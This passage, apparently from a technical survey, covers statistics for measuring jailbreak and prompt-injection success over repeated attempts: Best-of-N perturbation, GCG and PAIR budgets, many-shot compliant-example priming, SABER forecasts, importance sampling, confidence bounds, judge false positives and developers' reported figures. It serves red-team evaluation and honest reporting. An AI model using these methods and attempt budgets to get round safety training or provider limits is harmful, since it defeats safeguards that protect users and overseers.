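The evidence for a constant harmful share comes from averages over all requests, and the mix of requests the model answers changes during the attack, so a constant average could hide changes in individual requests. Suppose the model at first answers only request A, and 40% of those answers are harmful. Later it answers A and B equally often, and the harmful share is 60% for A and 20% for B. The average is still 40%, even though A's share has risen. Tracking each request separately would show whether this happens.

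The result means that refusals and useless answers are separate problems when designing an objective. The affirmative-response and entropy losses act only on the start of the answer, so they can help little once refusals are rare. AdvPrefix and REINFORCE are meant to reduce useless answers too, although REINFORCE didn't clearly do so in these tests. A test of a new objective should therefore report the shares of both refusals and useless answers, because a higher success rate alone doesn't show whether the answers became more harmful or the model just refused less.

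### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking uses no optimisation. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) make random changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capitalisation, and draw one response to each altered version. They stop at the first harmful response or after N attempts. In the budget problem, this is the uniform schedule with one sample per step, where each step takes almost no compute. The method needs no access to the model's parameters.

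"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack on 159 HarmBench requests and manually checked every response that its judge flagged. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4o. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 41% and 50%. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

The random changes contribute more than the repetition. On three commercial models, 500 altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 samples of the original request. Trying many different prompts helps because some work far better than others, as in the example with the useless prompts. Across 100 new samples from each prompt that had worked, the average success rate was between 15% and 46%, depending on the model. A success in a Best-of-N test therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has found a reliable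 prompt.

The attacked model has to process each altered prompt before answering it. If this took no extra compute, drawing one response from each prompt would always be at least as good as drawing several from fewer prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) extends the method to M responses per altered prompt. In its mathematical model, extra responses are worth about as much as extra prompts while M is small, and less once M reaches a level that depends on the attacked model. The fitted level is about 6 for Qwen2.5 3B, 15 for Gemma 2 9B, and under 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a new prompt takes more compute than another response, an attacker may therefore save compute by drawing a handful of responses from each prompt. Most of these experiments added noise to the attacked model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text, but a check with altered characters gave a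 similar pattern.

Best-of-N also works better with a better starting prompt. Hughes and colleagues preceded each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of example conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On their own, these examples gave a success rate of 6.3%. Combined with Best-of-N, they cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. The attacker can reuse the same examples for every request, but the model has to process them on every attempt, so compute falls by a smaller factor than the number of attempts.

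*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) measures the budget in tokens instead of attempts. Its attack surrounds the request with long, harmless text. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best length for this text was about 1,000 tokens, which allows nine attempts. The same budget would allow 100 attempts with a bare 100-token request, but those did worse. The budget excludes response tokens. Including them would make the short attempts look even less efficient, because there are more of them and each needs a response.

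Disguising a request in simple ways has become much less effective on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 such attempts on each model, of which 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The study concludes that the method is effectively neutralised, which holds for a single attempt. But if every request had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed at least once for 82% of requests. The successes may instead come from a few requests, in which case more attempts would help a persistent attacker much less.

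### Larger models and adaptive schedules

The four models in the main experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues also ran PAIR and BEAST on Llama 3.1 70B, where extra samples again gave large gains, but they didn't try GCG on it. Steps and samples both take more compute on a larger model, so the ratio between them should stay similar. But the effect of each step could change. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ten steps of GCG succeeded on 99% of requests with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but on 73% with the 7-billion version. The success rate of ten random picks from a set of prompt templates fell only from 99% to 94%. This suggests that repeated attempts that take little compute hold up better on larger models, although ten steps is a very short GCG run and 7 billion parameters is still small.

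All three schedules also treat every request alike, giving easy requests as many steps as hard ones, and the attack doesn't use early samples to decide what to do next. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, the revised method of Xiu and colleagues, adapts only by drawing extra samples for hard requests. A more adaptive version would estimate after each batch whether another step or more samples would help more. Results from other models could provide a first guess, because Hughes and colleagues found that mostly the same requests were hard for different models. The rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for the model with circuit breakers.

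### When the provider is watching

Someone who runs an open model privately can draw as many samples as the hardware allows. The provider of a hosted model can limit requests or block a suspicious user, which can make a better prompt much more valuable. Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Without blocking, 500 samples would almost certainly include a success. With blocking, the attacker has only about a 50% chance of succeeding, however many samples the budget allows. Raising the per-sample success probability to 10% increases this to 92%.

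Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a measure that gives less credit to successes that took many calls to the attacked model. Their discount lowers GCG's success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. But it counts GCG's optimisation steps as calls, even though an attacker with a private copy of the model can run those steps unseen by any provider. A success that used every allowed call still gets 80% of full credit, a figure Menon and Cheng chose rather than estimated from how often providers catch attackers.

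Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, show how much repeated attempts at prompt injection can matter even with safeguards. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

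A limit on attempts helps only if it is low enough. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a limit noticeably protected the stronger models but made little difference to weaker ones, which were jailbroken after a few attempts. On OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, most of the attack's improvement came between 10 and 50 attempts, so a limit of 10 would have prevented many of the successes, while a limit of 50 would have prevented few.

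## Measuring how often the attacked model fails

All these calculations need a success probability, which a tester can only estimate from samples. If k of n outputs sampled for an input have the property the tester wants, the natural estimate is k/n. With 3 successes in 50 samples, the estimate is 6%, but a true probability of 3% or 12% could easily have given the same count.

### Confidence intervals

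A 95% confidence interval gives the range of success probabilities that are consistent with the observed number of successes. The textbook formula for k successes in n trials, k/n plus or minus two standard errors, works badly when k is small. When k is zero, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. If the tester observes k successes, the upper end is the success probability at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the one at which k or more would. For 3 successes in 50 samples, the interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. The chance of at least one success in n samples rises with the success probability, so the tester can convert both ends into bounds on that chance. In this example, the interval for the chance of at least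 one success in 50 samples runs from 47% to more than 99.9%.

If none of the n samples succeeds, the tester mainly wants an upper bound. An input with success probability p gives no successes with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 samples without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the success probability is below 3%, and after 1,000 samples that it is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million samples without a single success. Scholten and colleagues use this one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson bound to limit how often a model can leak information.

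These bounds apply to one input. A test with 100 requests and 50 samples of each produces 5,000 outputs, but outputs for the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half the requests always succeed and half never do. Treating the outputs as independent gives the average success rate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. As an estimate of the success rate on other requests of the same kind, however, the average has a standard error of 5 points, because the test contains only 100 requests. The bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing 100 requests at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the success rate each time. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval.

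One batch of samples also gives the success rate at smaller sample sizes. If c of the n samples from an input succeeded, the chance that a random subset of N samples contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. With 3 successes in 50 samples, success within 10 samples comes out at 50%. Treating the estimate of 6% as exact would give 46%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The formula works only for N up to n, so larger numbers of attempts need either more samples or a model of how success grows.

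### What 10,000 samples turn up

The test by Angell and colleagues that drew 10,000 responses to each unaltered harmful request covered five models, at temperature 1. The table gives the share of the 313 requests for which the judge flagged at least one response:

| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
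| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 failed on the same number of requests, and Phi-4's count differed by only two. But with 10,000 samples, Llama 3.1 failed on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

Each row took about 3.1 million responses, but the margins for individual requests are still wide. For a request with 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. For a request with none, the success probability could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300 harmful responses a day if users sent that request a million times daily. Several methods try to learn more from fewer samples, but each requires an extra assumption.

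### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which harmful outputs are common. It then weights each output by how much less often the real model would have produced it. If q(y|x) is the proposal and h(y) is 1 for outputs the judge calls harmful and 0 for the rest, then

success probability = E[h(y) · p(y|x) / q(y|x)], averaged over outputs drawn from q.

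Suppose the real model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time and the proposal 50% of the time, and that every harmful answer is 500 times as likely under the proposal. Of 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/500 of a success, so the estimate is about 0.5/500, or 0.1%, with a typical relative error below 5%. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would have a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

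Angell and colleagues use a proposal that blends the original model with a less safe version of it. On harmful requests, and in separate tests for flattery and made-up facts, their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the real model can, but a single run may still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.05%, and the proposal produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss the second kind and give an estimate of about 0.05%, half the true figure. About one run in 200 will include it, and that one answer's weight of 50 will push the estimate above 10%.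 A tester who sees only a typical run can't tell that the estimate is wrong, because it looks stable and plausible.

A more extreme proposal produces more harmful answers, but it isn't always better, because those answers resemble the real model's less and so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the change and the blend by searching on a tenth of the requests, and the chosen proposal had the smallest error of those they compared.

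They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The check therefore supports the method only for failure rates down to roughly one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. The method also needs the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

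Because the estimates take little compute, the team could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the attacked model's safety training. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, but plain sampling confirmed that the top rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. Even an exact probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds when people make the same request in their own words.

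Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, but they don't reweight its outputs. They blend the two models' token scores in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original model, so they fit a line where compliance is common enough to measure and extend it to estimate the original model's rate.

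Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B refused in all of 100 samples, trying to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples and clearly beat importance sampling. However, the importance sampling used the less safe model unblended, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The test also rewards ranking requests correctly, which a method can do even if all its probability estimates are wrong by the same factor. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that nothing guarantees the straight line.

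### SABER: from 100 attempts to 1,000

Importance sampling estimates the success probability of a single input. Feng and colleagues' SABER method predicts how an attack's success rate over a set of requests will grow with more attempts.

Estimating each request's success probability from 100 attempts, then using it to calculate the chance of success within 1,000, is unreliable for requests with no successes so far. Their estimated probability is zero, so the calculation predicts that they will never succeed. But a request with a true probability of 1% would have no successes in 100 attempts more than a third of the time.

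SABER assumes instead that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average chance that a request survives N attempts is then

E[(1 − p)^N] ≈ K · N^(−a)

for large N, where K is a constant that depends on a and b. The parameter a describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. The smaller it is, the more very resistant requests there are, and the more slowly the remaining ones fall. SABER finds a and b by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each request. The version that did best then starts from the measured success rate within n attempts, R:

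predicted rate within N attempts = 1 − (1 − R) · (n/N)^a

If an attack succeeds on 70% of requests within 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.3, or 85%. For 10,000 attempts it is 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two attacked models and two judges. SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious approach. Its largest error was 6 points. It predicted too low a rate in nine of the twelve cases and too high a rate in two, so its forecasts tended to make the model look slightly safer than it was. Using only 40 of the requests raised the average error to 2.9 points. Giving requests unequal numbers of attempts also made the forecasts worse.

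The method can also predict how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three combinations of attack, model and judge would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

An interval for a gives an interval for the forecast. If a is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, the 85% forecast in the example becomes a range from 81% to 88%. But this range treats R as exact. When a tester wants to generalise to other requests, a rate of 70% measured on 159 requests has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the published formula gives intervals that are too narrow.

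The Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually. If a fifth of the requests are effectively impossible, the success rate will never pass 80%, but SABER's forecast will keep climbing towards 100%. This error may not be noticeable in a tenfold extrapolation, but it probably will be in a thousandfold one. The tester also has to refit the forecast whenever the attack, model, judge or set of requests changes.

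### Bounded continuation analysis

White-box access to a language model gives exact token probabilities, so a tester can add up the probabilities of many continuations without sampling. Bounded continuation analysis does this on a truncated tree of continuations. At each step, it keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, up to a maximum number of branches. A judge then labels the text at the end of each path, and the probabilities of the harmful paths are added up. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) used a share of 99%, at most two branches per step and a depth of eight tokens, which gives at most 256 paths.

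The method puts all the discarded probability into a category called "unknown" and doesn't rescale the paths it keeps. The total for the harmful paths is therefore a lower bound, and it has no sampling error. If the harmful paths add up to 3% and the unknown share is 10%, the true figure lies between 3% and 13%, provided the judge is right.

If two branches cover at least 99% of the probability at each of eight steps, the tree keeps at least 0.99^8, or 92%, of the total. The two-branch limit breaks this guarantee when more than two tokens are plausible. If the top two tokens cover only 70% at each step, the tree keeps 0.7^8, or 6%, and the remaining 94% is unknown. Results from this method should therefore report the unknown share. The method is especially prone to missing rare failures, because a harmful answer that starts with the third most likely token never enters the tree.

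Eight tokens are also only the beginning of an answer, so the method, like the affirmative-response loss, can count a compliant opening as a harmful answer. Its lower bound therefore applies to openings that the judge classifies as harmful.

On 100 harmful requests, four models gave no harmful greedy answers, but the analysis put the probability of a harmful answer at 21% for Mistral 7B, 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Kapoor and colleagues also tested the analysis on 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template per model. For each combination, they sampled 100 answers, had a different judge score them, and compared the success rate with the analysis's result. The rank correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. For each request, the template that the analysis ranked highest succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a template picked at random.

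The analysis is therefore useful for deciding where to sample, but not for replacing samples. In a further experiment that supports this, a search used the analysis to choose its final prompt against a DeepSeek model. The chosen prompt succeeded in 32% of runs, although 73% of runs had found at least one successful prompt.

### Bounds on the whole distribution of scores

A judge that grades severity from 0 to 1 allows a tester to ask how often the score passes 0.5, 0.8 or any other threshold. Scholten and colleagues bound all of these probabilities at once with a classical result, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, for every threshold x,

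P(score > x) ≤ (share of samples scoring above x) + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The added margin is 12 percentage points with 100 samples and 3.9 with 1,000. The bound assumes only that the samples are independent draws from the same output distribution. Because it covers every threshold, the tester may look at the scores before choosing one. A similar argument bounds the mean score. With 1,000 samples, the true mean is at most about 0.043 above the sample average, with at least 95% confidence. Scholten and colleagues also bound the standard deviation.

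However, this bound's margin doesn't shrink when the event is rare. If none of 1,000 samples scores above 0.8, the upper limit on the probability of such a score is 3.9% with this bound and 0.3% with the rule for zero successes. Reducing the margin to 0.1% would take 1.5 million samples. The binomial bound is therefore the better choice for a tester with one threshold fixed in advance, while this one is more useful for describing the scores as a whole.

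### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

A developer may also want to predict from a small test set how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They estimate each test query's success probability p and convert it to the score −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score at the high end. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

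If p is the probability that the worst query produces a harmful output, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by a constant. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in a hundred and one in 10,000 for the worst in a thousand. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%, and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is 1.7%. A test of a thousand queries could therefore produce no harmful output and still be enough to forecast a real risk at larger scale.

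Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test used sampled answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% probability of producing a harmful answer.

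The line describes only the kinds of query in the test set. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast is too low when the test set misses such a kind, and that it can be too high or too low when the tail bends away from the straight line. Chance variation in the test scores usually raises the forecast.

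They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, taking the risk to be the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Their remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line, which developers can do but outside testers can't. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

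Importance sampling can estimate the success probabilities used in such forecasts. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set and a simulated deployment, and the test set predicted the deployment's worst cases well. But the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets, which made this easier than predicting new requests. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the distribution the tester sampled, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model's answers.

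### Selection on noise

A search for an attack compares many inputs and keeps the one that looks best. With random outputs, the winner owes part of its score to luck. Suppose a search tries 512 inputs, as one step of GCG does, and tests each on 10 samples. All of them have a true success probability of 5%, so there is nothing to find. One input has a 1.15% chance of at least 3 successes in 10. The chance that at least one of the 512 reaches this is

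1 − (1 − 0.0115)^512 = 99.7%

The search will almost certainly return an input that appears to succeed at least 30% of the time, and there is a 41% chance that some input will appear to succeed at least 40% of the time.

A confidence interval calculated from the same samples doesn't correct the overestimate, because it is valid only for an input chosen before the tester saw the samples. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 6.7% to 65%, which excludes the true value of 5%. Taking more samples per input reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. With 100 samples each, the best of the 512 inputs would typically appear to succeed 12% or 13% of the time.

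To avoid this, the tester stops changing the input when the search ends and draws fresh samples of the model's output on it. In the example, 200 fresh samples would contain about 10 successes, for an estimate close to the true rate of 5%. The final count must exclude the search samples. If the tester uses the fresh samples to choose among five finalist inputs, those samples become part of the search, and the tester must draw another batch to measure the chosen input's success rate.

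The same rule applies to anything else a tester chooses based on results, such as the best step of a run, the best of several restarts, the number of optimisation steps or the temperature. For images, the final test needs new seeds. For a suffix meant to work on many requests, the final test also needs requests that the search didn't use.

A harmful answer found during the search can count as a success for an attacker who needs only one. But then the number of attempts has to include every answer the search generated and checked. In the example, that is 5,120 samples, and unaltered sampling, which succeeds 5% of the time, would have produced a harmful answer long before that.

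### When the judge is wrong

Measuring on fresh samples removes the effect of luck during the search, but every count still depends on the judge, whose false positives add up over repeated samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an input that never produces a harmful output has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 200 samples. Importance sampling and SABER don't fix this, because even an accurate estimate from them measures how often the judge flags an output, whether or not the judge is right.

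For a single input, the flagged share is p·d + (1 − p)·f, where d is the share of harmful outputs that the judge detects and f is its false-positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

If the judge flags 2% of outputs, detects 90% of harmful ones and has a false-positive rate f of 0.5%, the corrected success probability is 1.7%. If f were 1.5%, it would be 0.6%. The correction therefore needs a good estimate of f. The rule for zero successes implies that, to be confident that f is below 0.5%, people would have to label about 600 harmless outputs and find that the judge had flagged none of them. Those outputs should come from the attack under test, because a judge that classifies plain refusals perfectly may still misclassify the strange text that attacks produce.

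A second judge can filter out many false positives. If two judges each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will flag one harmless output in 40,000, and the chance of a false success in 200 samples falls to 0.5%. But judges often make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false positives, the chance is still 39%. The second judge should therefore come from a different model family and have played no part in the search. Requiring both judges to agree also misses more harmful outputs.

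Two judges can disagree substantially about how often the same attack succeeds. Feng and colleagues' tests included an attack on Llama 3.1 8B that randomly edits the text of requests. Within 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 97.6% of requests according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. That gap of 9.6 percentage points is nearly six times SABER's average forecasting error, so uncertainty about the judge can matter more than sampling uncertainty.

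People should check the flagged outputs. When measuring success within n samples, the checker can stop at each request's first confirmed harmful output, because one is enough for the request to count as a success. When estimating the success probability of a single input, the checker needs to review a random selection of the flagged outputs.

A random sample of unflagged outputs is also worth checking, since the judge may miss real harm. If a person reads 300 of 10,000 unflagged outputs and finds nothing harmful, the 3/n bound still allows about 100 harmful outputs among the 10,000. Checkers shouldn't know which attack or model produced an output, and two people should check at least some of the same outputs to show how often they agree.

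### Repeated attempts in developers' reports

System cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models, now often include results for repeated attempts, at least for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on this 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

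If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The measured rate at 100 attempts was much lower, at 63%, which suggests that some test cases were far harder than others. Fitting SABER's formula to the last two of the three measured points gives a value of about 0.25 for a, and a success rate of roughly 79% at 1,000 attempts if the pattern continued.

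VentureBeat reported more detailed February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, with separate rates for each type of system and for safeguards on and off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the July 2026 successor, Claude Opus 5. Its failure rate in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those two rates can be compared with each other, but the 2.0% after 15 attempts can't be compared with 33.6% after ten for Opus 4.5 without knowing that the attacks and test cases were the same.

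A rate measured at a single number of attempts is also a poor guide to the rate at larger numbers. The 2.0% would still be 2% after 1,000 attempts if a few test cases accounted for every success, but about 74% if all the cases were equally easy.

The same article reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations an attacker could create, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. The real risk could be higher because attackers choose their situations.

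### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a success rate or compare it with another:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Temperature, any rule for discarding unlikely tokens, maximum length, and how the model was running; for images, the sampler, number of steps and seeds |
| Samples per input | How many, from which prompts, and whether the tester drew them after the search ended |
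| Success at several n | For example 1, 10, 100 and the largest number drawn, with forecasts marked as forecasts |
| Intervals | The method, and whether it covers variation between requests |
| Compute | Separate figures for the search, the final samples and the judge, including failed runs |
| Judge | Model, version and threshold, its error rates on outputs from this attack, and the results of human checks |
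| Comparison | The same number of samples from the unaltered inputs, scored in the same way |

Here is an invented example of an entry. The test covers 100 requests, each with one prompt fixed after 250 steps of GCG. The tester drew 200 fresh samples per prompt at temperature 0.7, each up to 256 tokens long. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests within one sample (95% interval 9% to 19%), 41% within ten (32% to 50%) and 66% within 200 (57% to 75%). People confirmed at least one flagged answer for 61 of those 66 requests. When the requests were left unaltered, 23% succeeded within 200 samples, and people confirmed 20 of those 23.

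Publishing the number of successes for each request adds little work and lets others calculate the success rate at any smaller n, fit a forecast, and see whether a few requests account for most of the successes.
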